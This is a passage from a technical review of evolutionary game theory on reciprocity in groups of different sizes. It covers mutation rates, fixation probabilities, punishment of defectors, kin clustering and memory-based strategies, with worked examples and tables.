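Whether mutation can sustain cycles in short games depends on the available strategies. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied pairs who play a fixed number of rounds. Defecting is the best choice in the last round, and therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the first. They began with conditional cooperators who planned to defect from a certain round onwards, and proved that the population then has a stable state dominated by defection whenever the mutation rate is low enough. Next they added players who cooperate twice to win over a partner, and players who defect first but respond to such an invitation. In their simulations, cycles of cooperation could then persist at very low mutation rates. Threshold players, who never resume cooperation, have no equivalent of these strategies.

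Another assumption is that a mutant is equally likely to play any strategy. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested this for pairs of players. They described each strategy by its first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. When a mutation could change only one of these features, there was less cooperation than when any strategy could mutate into any other, and permanent defection overtook tit for tat under much weaker selection.

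This result may not hold for threshold strategies. If a mutation could raise or lower a player's threshold by only one step, all the mutant offspring of permanent defectors would be strict players, compared with only one in five in groups of four when all mutations are equally likely. A population of defectors would therefore produce more of the mutants that can break it up. Tolerance would also build up more slowly in a cooperative population, because a strict player's descendants would need several mutations to become unconditional cooperators.

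Finally, all groups in the model are the same size, but the threshold in Molander's mixture depends on the group size n. At P = 0.32, the conditional cooperators in the mixture require one cooperating partner in groups of four, two in groups of five and three in groups of ten. No single threshold would suit a population with groups of all these sizes, and Eriksson and Lindgren expected that stable cooperation would be hard to achieve in such a population. They suggested that players might instead inherit a preference for groups of a certain size, in which case selection could favour the sizes at which cooperation does best.

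## 2006 to 2026: How rare mutations must be, and what more frequent ones do

In a game that ends, selection always works against a lone strict reciprocator among defectors. In a finite population, its strategy may still spread by chance until it is common enough for selection to favour it. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, showed how to calculate the long-run effect of such chance events when mutations are very rare. Many later models of reciprocity use their method.

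### Jumping between uniform populations

In Fudenberg and Imhof's model, players copy strategies already in use, so without mutation a strategy that has disappeared cannot return. Chance eventually eliminates all strategies but one, and the population stays uniform until a mutant appears. The mutant's strategy then either dies out or takes over. The probability that it takes over is its fixation probability.

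As the mutation rate approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time in uniform states, and nearly all the rest with only two strategies present. The time it spends in each uniform state depends only on how often each kind of mutant appears and on the fixation probabilities, which makes the calculation much simpler. If 100 players can use any of the eleven threshold strategies for groups of ten, the population has 47 trillion possible compositions, but only eleven are uniform.

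Suppose that 20 people form random groups of four to dig ditches, with the same costs and benefits as in the meadow. Groups last three years on average, and everyone plays either the strict strategy s_3 or permanent defection. Now and then, one person compares payoffs with another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how many more hours the other person earns on average, and β is the intensity of selection. With β at 0.1, people copy someone who earns 10 hours more 73 per cent of the time, and someone who earns the same 50 per cent of the time.

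Let D_i be the mutant strategy's average payoff minus the resident's when i people use the mutant strategy. In a population of N, the fixation probability is

φ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β(D_1 + … + D_k))), summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

If the two strategies always earn the same, φ is 1/N, or 5 per cent here. Strict players earn more than defectors only when there are at least 13 of them, so a lone strict mutant succeeds just 1.07 per cent of the time. A lone defector in a strict population succeeds 0.44 per cent of the time. Selection works against both mutants, but the strict one succeeds about two and a half times as often. If both kinds of mutant are equally common, the population is strict for

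1.07/(1.07 + 0.44) = 71 per cent of the time.

With 100 people instead of 20, the population would defect less than 1/400,000 of the time. But it might take a very long time to start cooperating, because a strict mutant among defectors would succeed only about once in 110,000 attempts.

The result is very different if people can also cooperate unconditionally. In a strict population of 100, a lone unconditional cooperator earns the same as everyone else and has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over by drift. Once unconditional cooperators have taken over, almost half of the defectors who appear succeed. Leaving universal defection is much harder than returning to it, so the population now defects 99.9 per cent of the time.

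Even when all mutations are rare, their relative frequency matters. Fudenberg and Imhof give the example of a two-player game with three strategies, each the best reply to itself. In a population of ten, one strategy prevails 6 per cent of the time, but 87 per cent if its players mutate a hundred times less often. McAvoy (2015) gave another proof of their theorem in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* and extended it to more general kinds of imitation.

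### Can chance establish reciprocity in larger groups?

The 1988 argument against reciprocity in larger groups assumed an infinite population, where reciprocators must exceed a threshold share before they can spread. In *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, Kurokawa and Ihara (2009) studied the same problem in a finite population of N individuals. They asked when selection gives a lone reciprocator a better chance of replacing the defectors than the 1/N it would have under drift alone.

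For pairs in a large population under weak selection, the answer was already known as the one-third law. Selection favours the replacement if reciprocators do better than defectors once they make up a third of the population. Kurokawa and Ihara generalised this law to groups of n. For strict players in the linear game, the threshold share p* must be less than

[2/(n(n + 1))]^(1/(n − 1)).

This limit is 33 per cent in pairs, 51 per cent in groups of five and 64 per cent in groups of ten. It rises with group size because strict players gain most when nearly everyone is strict, and these gains late in the takeover partly make up for their losses at the start.

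Written as a condition on the length of the game, the law requires

w/(1 − w) > [n(n + 1)/2] · (c − b/n)/(b − c).

One can also ask when the population would be strict more often than not, if strict players and defectors were the only types and mutations were very rare. In a large population, this requires w/(1 − w) to be greater than n(c − b/n)/(b − c). With b at 1.5 and c at 1, the two conditions give:

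| Group size | Further rounds for a strict mutant to do better than drift | Further rounds for the population to be strict most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
| 10 | 94 | 17 |
| 20 | 389 | 37 |
| 50 | 2,474 | 97 |

Group size still matters, but far less than it did for rare reciprocators in infinite populations.

However, doing better than drift is a low standard, since in a population of 10,000 it means succeeding more than once in 10,000 attempts. The law also assumes that selection is weak. If the 20 ditch diggers stay together for ten years on average instead of three, they easily meet its condition, and under very weak selection a strict mutant would succeed more than 5 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it succeeds only 2.9 per cent of the time, because stronger selection makes the early losses harder to survive.

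Kurokawa and Ihara also found that larger groups can make it easier for reciprocity to emerge, for example when many people can enjoy a good without reducing anyone's share. Suppose that a cooperator gives up 1 and every member receives 0.6, whatever the size of the group. A strict mutant then needs six further rounds in pairs to do better than drift, but only 2.9 in groups of four and 4.4 in groups of ten.

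### How small the mutation rate must be

Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem describes what happens as the mutation rate approaches zero. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, calculated how close to zero the rate has to be for the theorem's prediction to be accurate. They studied two strategies in a game between pairs, using the same copying rule as in the ditch example. In each step one player either mutates, with probability μ, or considers copying someone else. They compared the share of time the population spends in each composition with the share the theorem predicts. They defined the error as half the sum of the absolute differences, which lies between 0 and 1.

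The result depends on whether selection can maintain a mixture of the two strategies. If it cannot, the approximation is good when μ is well below 1/(N ln N). This limit is about one in 460 for a population of 100, one in 6,900 for 1,000 and one in 92,000 for 10,000. These figures show only how the limit scales with N. In a population of 100 with two strategies that always earn the same, the bound guarantees an error below 0.05 only if fewer than about one step in 80,000 is a mutation.

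If each strategy does better when it is rare, so that the two can coexist, the mutation rate μ must be below something on the order of e^(−N)/√N. For a population of 100, this is about 4 × 10^-45, which is lower than any realistic mutation rate. The threshold is so low because selection keeps returning the population to the mixture, and only a very unlikely sequence of chance events can eliminate one of the strategies before the next mutant appears.

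This is a serious problem for applying the finite-population method to Molander's stable mixtures. Molander assumed an infinite population, in which chance never eliminates a strategy, and then let mutations become rare. Fudenberg and Imhof fixed the population size and let mutations become so rare that chance always eliminates one of the strategies before the next mutation. Both approaches assume rare mutations, but the mixtures persist only in Molander's.

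The better approximation depends on how strongly selection maintains a mixture. Wu and colleagues note that if β falls as N grows, so that Nβ stays at about 1, the milder limit of 1/(N ln N) applies to every game. Larger groups have a similar effect, because they make selection in Molander's mixtures very weak.

When players copy one another, the time until chance eliminates one of the two strategies grows roughly as e^(βNA), where A is the area between the payoff-difference curve and zero, from the stable mixture to whichever uniform state is easier to reach. In an endless game with P = 0.25, T = 1.2, β = 1 and 10,000 players, the exponent βNA is about 260 in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than 2 in groups of ten. Mixtures in groups of three are therefore practically permanent, while in groups of ten chance can eliminate the few conditional cooperators almost as easily as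 it could without selection.

So the uniform-state method is least reliable where Molander's mixtures contain the most cooperation. In 2017, Vítor Vasconcelos and colleagues addressed this problem in *Stochastic Dynamics through Hierarchically Embedded Markov Chains* by adding selected mixed populations to the states between which the population can jump. Their method can then estimate how long a population stays in a stable mixture without following every possible composition.

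For more than two strategies, Wu and colleagues speculated that the milder limit holds if no stable mixture exists. Even by that limit, the mutation rate of 10^-4 that Eriksson and Lindgren used for 10,000 players was about nine times too high for mutations to count as rare.

### More frequent mutation in pairs

Models of reciprocity often assume that mutations are rare because this makes simulations much faster and the results easier to interpret. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that experiments suggest people try new strategies far more often than this assumption allows. They therefore simulated populations with a wide range of mutation rates.

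Their players met in pairs for an endless game in which each could pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. The giver received none of this benefit, so b only had to exceed c for cooperation to be worthwhile. In the main simulations, a strategy consisted of the probability of cooperating after the partner had cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner had defected. Players adopted a random new strategy with a probability equal to the mutation rate, and otherwise considered copying another player. Most populations had 100 members, and the simulations ran for at least a billion updates.

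When mutations were very rare, there was little cooperation if b was less than twice c. With mutation rates of 1 to 3 per cent, cooperation was common even at lower benefits. For strategies that also took the player's own last move into account, the best rates were 3 to 5 per cent.

Cooperation was highest at an intermediate mutation rate. When every update was a mutation, players cooperated half the time because they chose at random. As the mutation rate fell, cooperation first dropped almost to zero, since defectors did best against so many random strategies. It then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent at a mutation rate of around 10 per cent, and had fallen again by a rate of around one in 10,000.

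Tkadlec and colleagues explained this with a simpler model containing only defectors, unconditional cooperators and players of generous tit for tat, who always return cooperation and sometimes forgive defection. When c was 70 per cent of b and there were 100 players, about 90 per cent of moves were cooperative at mutation rates between 2.5 and 6.3 per cent. At rates below 0.4 per cent, virtually everyone defected.

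Frequent mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It keeps adding generous players to a population of defectors until there are enough of them to benefit from meeting one another. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population, which gives generous players an advantage over unconditional cooperators and stops the unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced the unconditional cooperators with a second copy of the defectors, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates.

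So drift towards unconditional cooperation causes the collapse here, as it does among the 100 ditch diggers. In Eriksson and Lindgren's cycles, mutation itself made the cooperators more tolerant. In the 2023 simulations, by contrast, mutation was frequent enough to supply defectors constantly, so selection acted against excessive tolerance before it could build up.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, published by Martin Nowak in August 2026, extended the work on pairs to much larger populations. Tkadlec and colleagues had calculated each player's payoff against everyone else. Nowak instead had each player choose one random partner per generation, which allowed simulations of up to 100,000 players. The strategies depended on both players' moves in the last one or two rounds.

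With 100 players, many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma still produced low payoffs. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, the average payoff reached its maximum in every version tested. This rate is about 70 times 1/(N ln N), so the populations were far from the rare-mutation limit. Under strong selection, populations of 1,000 spent nearly all their time cooperating at mutation rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent. Cooperation remained high even when it cost 99.7 per cent of the benefit it produced.

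Population size mattered because it affected how long cooperation lasted once established. In populations of 100, periods of cooperation became shorter as mutation increased. In populations of 500 or 1,000, they stayed the same length or became longer, until mutation was so frequent that it overwhelmed selection. Nowak attributes this to the diversity of strategies in large populations, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

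The results also depend on which mutants appear. In most of these simulations, each probability in a new strategy had one chance in three of being almost 0 and one in three of being almost 1, so nearly deterministic strategies such as tit for tat appeared often. When Nowak drew the probabilities evenly from the whole range, few games reached the maximum payoff.

Neither study simulated groups of more than two, and there are reasons to doubt that frequent mutation would help larger groups as much. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* reports that larger populations tend to make lasting cooperation easier to evolve, at least in two-player games, but that larger groups make it harder.

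For example, if b is 1.5, c is 1 and games last 100 rounds on average, strict players can spread among defectors once their share of the population reaches 0.5 per cent in pairs, but 64 per cent in groups of ten. A mutation rate of a few per cent could easily supply the smaller share. Mutant defectors in a cooperative population also do more damage in larger groups, because a strict player is more likely to be grouped with one.

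## 1992 to 2016: Punishing defectors and grouping with relatives

Threshold players cannot single out a defector, and rare reciprocators have few willing partners, however often mutations occur. From 1992 on, Boyd and various co-authors worked on both problems by studying players who could punish individual defectors and by replacing the 1988 assumption about relatives with a more realistic one.

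### Fining the defector

In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) let players give up some of their own payoff to harm a defector directly. Suppose the neighbours fine anyone who does not dig, and the fine is worth 6 hours of his time. He saves 2 hours a year by not digging in a group of four, and almost 5 in a group of a thousand. The fine is larger than either saving, so it can keep defectors out of a group of any size. It harms only the defector, so the others have no reason to stop digging.

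But someone has to impose the fine. Second-order free riders cooperate but leave the punishing to others, so they do better than the punishers whenever there is someone to punish. Boyd and Richerson found two ways punishment could still persist.

One is that a single person may gain enough from cooperation to coerce everyone else alone. Suppose fining a neighbour takes an hour and makes him dig every year afterwards. A lone punisher among three defectors spends 3 hours on fines and then gains 7 hours a year, because everybody digs. A second punisher in the same group would add nothing. Henrich and Boyd note that such punishment may spread at first but cannot become more than moderately common, so a few people do all the punishing. Punishing alone also becomes harder as groups grow. In a group of a thousand with the same b and c, the punisher would spend 999 hours on fines to gain the same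 7 hours a year, and would need more than 140 years to recover them.

The other way works without such private gain. Moralistic players dig, fine anyone who does not dig, and fine anyone who fails to fine a defector. Among moralists, a second-order free rider saves an hour by not punishing and then loses 6 hours to a fine. Everyone shares the time spent on punishment, which stays low because there is rarely anyone to punish.

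The argument doesn't depend on the ditch being useful. If the moralists required everyone to spend 5 hours a year filling it in, a neighbour would still do better to obey than to be fined 6 hours. The "anything else" in the paper's title refers to rules like this one. Punishment can therefore explain why a group keeps to a rule without explaining why the rule is a good one.

Fowler (2005) disputed this in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*. In his model people could also decline to take part, and he concluded that punishment then enforces only strategies that improve payoffs. A neighbour who could give up his share of the meadow would rather leave than spend his time filling in the ditch. The objection is convincing where leaving is easy, but someone born into a village with nowhere else to go may still have to obey a harmful rule.

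### The falling cost of punishment

Once most people cooperate, punishing is a much smaller sacrifice than cooperating. In a group of ten with b at 12 hours and c at 5, a neighbour who digs gives up 3.8 hours a year compared with one who does not, however many others dig. The time spent punishing depends on how many people defect. If each member misses one year in fifty, and ten punishers share the hour it takes to fine each absentee, each punisher spends an average of 72 seconds a year on it.

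In 2003 Boyd and Richerson, with the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, used a simulation to test whether competition between groups could make up for such a small loss. They simulated 128 groups and varied the group size from a handful of members to more than a hundred. Groups sometimes came into conflict, and those with more cooperators were more likely to win. The winners' strategies then replaced the losers'. Without punishment, cooperation stayed common only in small groups, but punishment kept it common in considerably larger ones.

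Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argued that punishment can evolve without competition between groups. Earlier models had made punishers respond to every act of free riding. In the 2015 simulations, punishers could evolve to respond only occasionally, which greatly reduced what they lost by punishing in large groups. Punished free riders could also start cooperating, which benefited the punisher, and individuals belonged to several overlapping groups. With these changes, selection between individuals was enough to produce both punishment and cooperation.

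### Punishing together

When punishers are rare, each still faces many defectors alone. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, attributed this difficulty partly to models in which punishers attacked every defector, even when outnumbered. Ethnographers describe people as more cautious, gossiping first and acting together once most of the group thinks the punishment is justified.

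In the 2010 model, punishers begin by giving up some payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers cooperate and jointly punish anyone who defects. If too few signal, the punishers defect and lose only what they gave up to signal. Non-punishers defect until someone punishes them, and then cooperate to avoid further punishment.

Punishers also lose less when they act together. In the main calculations, four people who punish a defector together lose, in total, a quarter of what one person would lose alone. Each group has 18 members and lasts 25 rounds on average, and players who mean to cooperate fail to do so one time in ten. Sending the signal, being punished and punishing someone alone each reduce a player's payoff by 1.5c. By these figures, with b at 4c, a lone punisher who punished all 17 others would lose about 24c over the life of the group,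 while four punishers acting together would gain about 54c each.

When groups form at random, punishers cannot spread from very low numbers, because signaling lowers their payoff and they rarely find enough allies. Above a certain share of the population, they spread and settle into a stable mixture with non-punishers. This is possible if punishers require at least one ally when b is 4c, or at least three when b is 2c.

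Relatedness within groups can let punishers spread when they are rare. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set relatedness at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Punishers who required one, two or three allies could spread however rare they were when b was 4c, but none could when b was 2c. The results were similar in groups of 72, and at lower relatedness, if the ratio of benefit to cost was somewhat higher.

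Punishers and non-punishers coexist for the same reason that tolerant reciprocators and defectors do, but a few punishers can make everyone cooperate. When four punishers in a group of 18 were enough to do this, groups achieved about two thirds of the gains possible with higher thresholds.

Second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish, do little harm here. They replace the other non-punishers because they avoid the first punishment, but the share of punishers stays about the same. A punisher who stopped punishing in a group at the threshold would end cooperation there and be worse off.

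The model depends on punishers' combined losses from punishing falling as more of them take part. If four punishers together lost as much as one punishing alone, punishers would have to be much more common before selection favoured them. Signalling must also reduce a person's payoff enough to deter people who would signal and then leave the punishing to others.

### Why cooperators cluster

The 2010 model, like the 1988 one, treated each partner's strategy as an independent draw. In 2014 Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente instead worked out how migration would distribute relatives among groups. Their model is based on hunter-gatherers who live in bands of 10 to 50 people. Each band belongs to an ethnolinguistic group of several hundred to a few thousand people who share a language. In every generation, people form new bands at random within the ethnolinguistic group, and immigrants from other ethnolinguistic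 groups replace a small fraction m of its members.

Over many generations, chance makes a strategy fairly common in some ethnolinguistic groups and eliminates it from others. Migration only partly evens out these differences. If you have a strategy that is rare overall and one of your bandmates shares it, you probably live in an ethnolinguistic group where it is common, so your other bandmates are more likely to share it too.

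For ethnolinguistic groups of N people, relatedness is approximately

r = 1/(1 + 2Nm).

r is about 0.02 with 500 people and 5 per cent immigration per generation, the figures used in a classic model of hunter-gatherers. Boyd and colleagues also cite two genetic estimates for living foragers, about 0.01 and 0.07.

Let Pr(j) be the chance that a rare cooperator's band of n people contains exactly j cooperators, counting that player, and let ℓ = 1/r − 1. Then

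Pr(1) = ℓ/(n + ℓ − 1), and Pr(j) = Pr(j − 1) · (n − j + 1)/(n − j + ℓ).

In a band of ten with r = 0.1, ℓ equals 9. The player is the only cooperator with probability 9/18, or 50 per cent. Multiplying that by 9/17 gives a 26 per cent chance of two cooperators, and multiplying again by 8/16 gives a 13 per cent chance of three. The next table compares these results with those for independent partners.

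| Cooperators in the band, including the player | Clustered | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 26% | 39% |
| 3 | 13% | 17% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 6 or 7 | 1.4% | 0.09% |
| 8 or more | 0.11% | 0.0003% |

The average is 1.9 cooperators in both columns. Clustering leaves more cooperators on their own, but it produces far more bands in which nearly everyone cooperates. The chance that all ten cooperate is one in 48,620, compared with one in a billion for independent partners.

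### How many rounds rare cooperators need

Boyd and colleagues combined these probabilities with the repeated linear public goods game. They studied bands of 10 and 40, with a tolerant strategy that requires about a quarter of the band to cooperate and a demanding one that requires four fifths. In a band of 10, these thresholds are three and eight cooperators, or s_2 and s_7 in the notation that counts only the other members. The next table, calculated from their formulas, gives the average number of rounds a rare cooperator needs to do better than a defector.

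| Band size | Cooperators required | b/c | Rounds, r = 0.02 | Rounds, r = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | never enough | never enough |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 96 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 million | 5,700 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 million | 810 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 86,000 | 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 2 | never enough | never enough |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 37,000 | 56 |
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 1,550 | 4.3 |
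| 40 | 32 | 2 | over 10^15 | 5 million |
| 40 | 32 | 4 | over 10^15 | 1.1 million |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | over 10^15 | 185,000 |

Where the table gives one round, cooperation spreads through kinship alone, without any repetition.

When b/c is 2, no number of rounds is enough for the tolerant strategy to succeed. A band of ten needs five cooperators for them to break even, but under this strategy they keep cooperating when there are only three. At r = 0.07, the bands that reach its threshold contain about 3.5 cooperators on average, so the cooperators lose by continuing, and more rounds add to the loss. The demanding strategy avoids this loss, but bands rarely contain enough cooperators to meet its threshold.

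Boyd and colleagues considered a hundred or more rounds reasonable for frequent activities such as sharing food, but less plausible for rare ones such as warfare. By that standard, tolerant cooperators can often spread in bands of ten. Whether they can spread in bands of forty depends on which estimate of relatedness is right. With b/c at 4, they need 56 rounds at r = 0.07 and about 5 million at r = 0.01. The demanding strategy could plausibly spread only in small bands with relatedness near 0.1, where it needs about 94 rounds at the same b/c. The table holds relatedness constant as bands grow, although members of larger groups tend to be less closely related.

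Even where tolerant cooperators can spread, they settle into a mixture with defectors, and many bands then have too few cooperators to sustain cooperation.

Real foragers often live with family, so their bands do not form at random. To see whether this matters, Boyd and colleagues calculated the distribution for bands that exchange only some of their members. If more than half of each band moved in every generation, the result was close to the simpler model's. They thought the simpler model was adequate for foragers, whose close relatives typically make up less than a tenth of their band.

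Strong selection would be a greater problem. If it changed the strategies in an ethnolinguistic group faster than migration and chance did, cooperators would compete mainly with defectors from their own ethnolinguistic group. Bands form at random within that group, so rare cooperators would be no more likely than defectors to end up with other cooperators.

### A rule for large groups

In 2016 Schonmann and Boyd reduced these calculations to a simple approximation. Let θ be the fraction of a group that must cooperate for cooperation to continue. Suppose that a lone cooperator loses L in a round, and that a cooperator in a group exactly at the threshold gains G. If groups have a fixed size and compete to found new groups, rare cooperators spread when

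1/(1 − w) > (L/G) · [(1 − θ)^(−ℓ) − 1],

where ℓ is again 1/r − 1. The left side is the average number of rounds.

The quantity (1 − θ)^ℓ is roughly the chance that a rare cooperator's group reaches the threshold. The expression in square brackets is therefore the number of failed groups for every successful one, and the successful group has to earn enough to cover the first-round losses of all the others. With r at 0.07, its value rises steeply with the threshold:

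| Share of the group that must cooperate | Failed groups per successful group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18 |
| 25% | 45 |
| 40% | 887 |
| 50% | 10,015 |

Relatedness matters just as much. If a tenth of the group must cooperate, there are 174 failures per success when r is 0.02, but 12 when r is 0.04. If 65 per cent must cooperate, there are more than 12,000 failures per success even when r is 0.1. So at modest relatedness, strategies can spread if they need only a small minority to cooperate, but not if they need nearly everyone.

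Group size enters the formula only through relatedness. The rule assumes large groups, so it depends on the fraction of members who must cooperate rather than the number. It also assumes weak selection, little migration and low relatedness. It covers many kinds of payoff, as long as lone cooperators lose and cooperators at the threshold gain.

If groups can grow, cooperators may raise so many offspring that their group becomes crowded, and competition for space or food cancels part of what they gained. Schonmann and Boyd added a correction for this and tested it in simulations with 100,000 groups. Two of these simulations had about 80 members per group, θ at 0.2 and relatedness at about 0.11. Cooperation needed 8 rounds to spread when crowding had a weak effect on reproduction and 232 when the effect was five times as strong. The corrected rule predicted 9 and 238. In the most crowded conditions,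 cooperation cannot spread however long the game lasts.

### A minority of punishers

Clustering also makes punishers more likely to end up in the same group, and a group that reaches its threshold number of punishers gains much more than one with the same number of tolerant cooperators. In a band of ten, three tolerant cooperators produce only their own three contributions, while three punishers can produce ten by making the others contribute.

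Boyd and colleagues compared punishers with tolerant cooperators in a simplified game in which everyone defects in the first round while the punishers impose their penalties. If there are enough punishers, everyone cooperates from then on. This is a best case for punishment, because policing is assumed to cost nothing after the first round. For bands of ten, they set the first-round cost to each punisher at c. With b/c at 2 and r at 0.07, punishers with a threshold of three punishers in the band could spread if the game lasted about 8 rounds. Tolerant cooperators with the same threshold could not spread however long the game lasted.

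In bands of forty with a threshold of ten, a first-round cost of 4c, and relatedness (r) of 0.07, punishers need about 74 rounds. If r is 0.02, they need about 10,800, so punishment does not remove the dependence on relatedness.

Schonmann and Boyd concluded that punishment is the more likely explanation where nearly everyone in a large group cooperates. Their example is the Turkana of East Africa. Nearly all Turkana men take part in warfare, although no formal institution can force them to. Under tolerant reciprocity, most men would stay home, and reciprocity that required nearly everyone to cooperate would have had great difficulty getting started.

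## 1997 to 2026: Strategies that remember more or respond by degrees

Threshold players count the cooperators in the last round and stop cooperating for good if there are too few. People can also forgive a lapse, consider earlier rounds or contribute a little less than before. If group size mattered only because threshold strategies are crude, its effect should fade once players have these options.

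Hauert and Schuster studied how group size and memory affect cooperation in *Effects of increasing the number of players and memory size* (1997). A player who remembers one round can have a different probability of cooperating for each combination of its own last move and the number of others who cooperated, which makes 2n probabilities in a group of n. Calculating the payoffs requires following a group through all 2^n combinations of moves, using a 2^n-by-2^n table with 1,024 entries for groups of five and more than a million for groups of ten. Hauert and Schuster went no further than groups of five. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues report in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (2015) that even within that range, larger groups made cooperation harder to evolve.

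### Matching the average contribution

In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, Takezawa and Price (2010) let players contribute any amount instead of all or nothing. Their reciprocators base how much they give on the average contribution of the other members.

Suppose three neighbours each match the average of what the others dug the year before, and the fourth never digs. The three each dig for 5 hours in the first year, which is a full contribution. In the second year each digs for 3 hours 20 minutes, because the others averaged two thirds of a full contribution, and in the third year for about 2 hours 13 minutes. Cooperation declines gradually, and more slowly in larger groups. With one defector among a hundred, the others cut their work by about 1 per cent a year.

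A contribution now has a small effect on everyone who matches. Let x be the share of the population that does so, while the rest give nothing. In a large group, one extra unit of work costs a player c − b/n. In the next round the matchers together add x units, in the round after that x², and so on. The player receives b/n from each of these units, so matching beats defecting when

wx > 1 − b/(nc).

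The fraction b/(nc) is the part of a contribution that comes back to the person who made it, which economists call the marginal per capita return. If it stays at 60 per cent and games last 100 rounds on average, the shares that reciprocators need in order to spread are:

| Group size | Strict players | Players who match the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 34% |
| 100 | 91% | 40% |

These figures are worked examples, but they agree with Takezawa and Price's main finding that graded reciprocity had a much wider basin of attraction than all-or-nothing reciprocity. The basin widened further as the return on contributions rose. In a talk on the model, Takezawa said that the improvement held even for random groups of more than a hundred.

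Graded reciprocity still has difficulty spreading when it is rare. By the formula, matchers who make up 5 per cent of the population can spread only if a contributor gets back more than 95 per cent of each contribution. Takezawa and Price likewise found that graded reciprocators could realistically invade a population of defectors only when the return was close to its maximum. Grouping with like-minded players helped graded reciprocity much more than it helped the all-or-nothing kind. That makes sense, because a matcher gains something from each like-minded partner, while a strict player gains only when all its partners are strict.

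The comparison also depends on b growing with the group. If b stays at 1.5 and c at 1, a contributor in a group of ten gets back only 15 per cent of its contribution. Players who match exactly then need a share of 71 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for strict players, so responding by degrees is a disadvantage.

### Cooperating only after a unanimous round

Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, kept all-or-nothing contributions but allowed every possible response to the number of cooperators in the last round. A strategy is a first move plus a fixed reply to each number of cooperators from zero to n, so there are 64 strategies in groups of four and 4,096 in groups of ten. They studied groups of two to ten in a population of 100, with games lasting 25 rounds on average and very rare mutations. Each player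 did the opposite of what it intended 5 per cent of the time.

The most successful strategy was one that no threshold player can use. All-or-none players cooperate after a round in which everyone cooperated or everyone defected, and defect after any other round. If four neighbours all follow this rule and one of them fails to turn up by mistake in the second year, they recover as follows:

| Year | What the neighbours do | Absent neighbour | Each of the others |
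|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all dig | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | one misses the digging by mistake | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | nobody digs, because year 2 was not unanimous | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | all dig, because year 3 was unanimous | 7 | 7 |

Because of the mistake, the absent neighbour loses 5 hours in total and each of the others loses 10. Strict players would have lost 7 hours a year for as long as the group lasted.

A deliberate defector does not gain from this forgiveness. The other three dig, stop for a year, see that nobody has dug and start again, so the defector gets 9 hours every second year. That averages 4.5 hours a year, compared with 7 for members of a group without defectors. In general, all-or-none players keep defectors out of an endless game if

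b/c > 2n/(n + 1).

The required ratio is 1.33 in pairs and 1.82 in groups of ten, and it never exceeds 2. As with strict players, group size is hardly an obstacle to sustaining cooperation.

Unconditional cooperators don't drift in easily either. Suppose one joins three all-or-none players and somebody makes a mistake. The three stop digging but the unconditional cooperator continues, so no round is unanimous and the three keep free riding. They gain 3 hours a year and the unconditional cooperator loses 2, until another mistake ends the pattern. Mistakes therefore put unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage, which is why Pinheiro and colleagues found the all-or-none strategy robust against neutral drift towards unconditional cooperation.

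The same forgiveness makes the strategy harder to establish. A strict player among defectors loses c − b/n once, while an all-or-none player loses it every second round. In an endless game without mistakes, all-or-none players do better than defectors only when their share x of the population satisfies

x^(n − 1) > (c − b/n)/(b − c).

This is exactly the share that strict players would need if games lasted two rounds on average. In the meadow the share is 66 per cent, and longer games don't lower it. Pinheiro and colleagues also found that selection favours all-or-none players over defectors only when their number exceeds a critical value, which falls as the benefit of cooperation rises.

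Mistakes interrupt cooperation more often in larger groups, as they do among strict players. At an error rate of 5 per cent, all-or-none players set out to cooperate in about 90 per cent of rounds in pairs, 60 per cent in groups of ten and 8 per cent in groups of fifty. Selection can partly adjust to this. In groups of five with error rates above 10 per cent, the strategies that evolved also cooperated after a nearly unanimous round.

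### Looking back over several rounds

In large groups, stopping for one round is too mild a response to keep defectors out when b is less than about twice c. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, therefore extended the rule to longer memories. Their players cooperate only if each of the last k rounds was unanimous, so a single defection leads to k rounds without cooperation. No mutant can earn more than these players, whatever its memory, if

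k ≥ (c − b/n)/(b − c)

in the linear game. The top of the fraction is what a player gains by defecting once, and the bottom is what it loses in each round of the pause.

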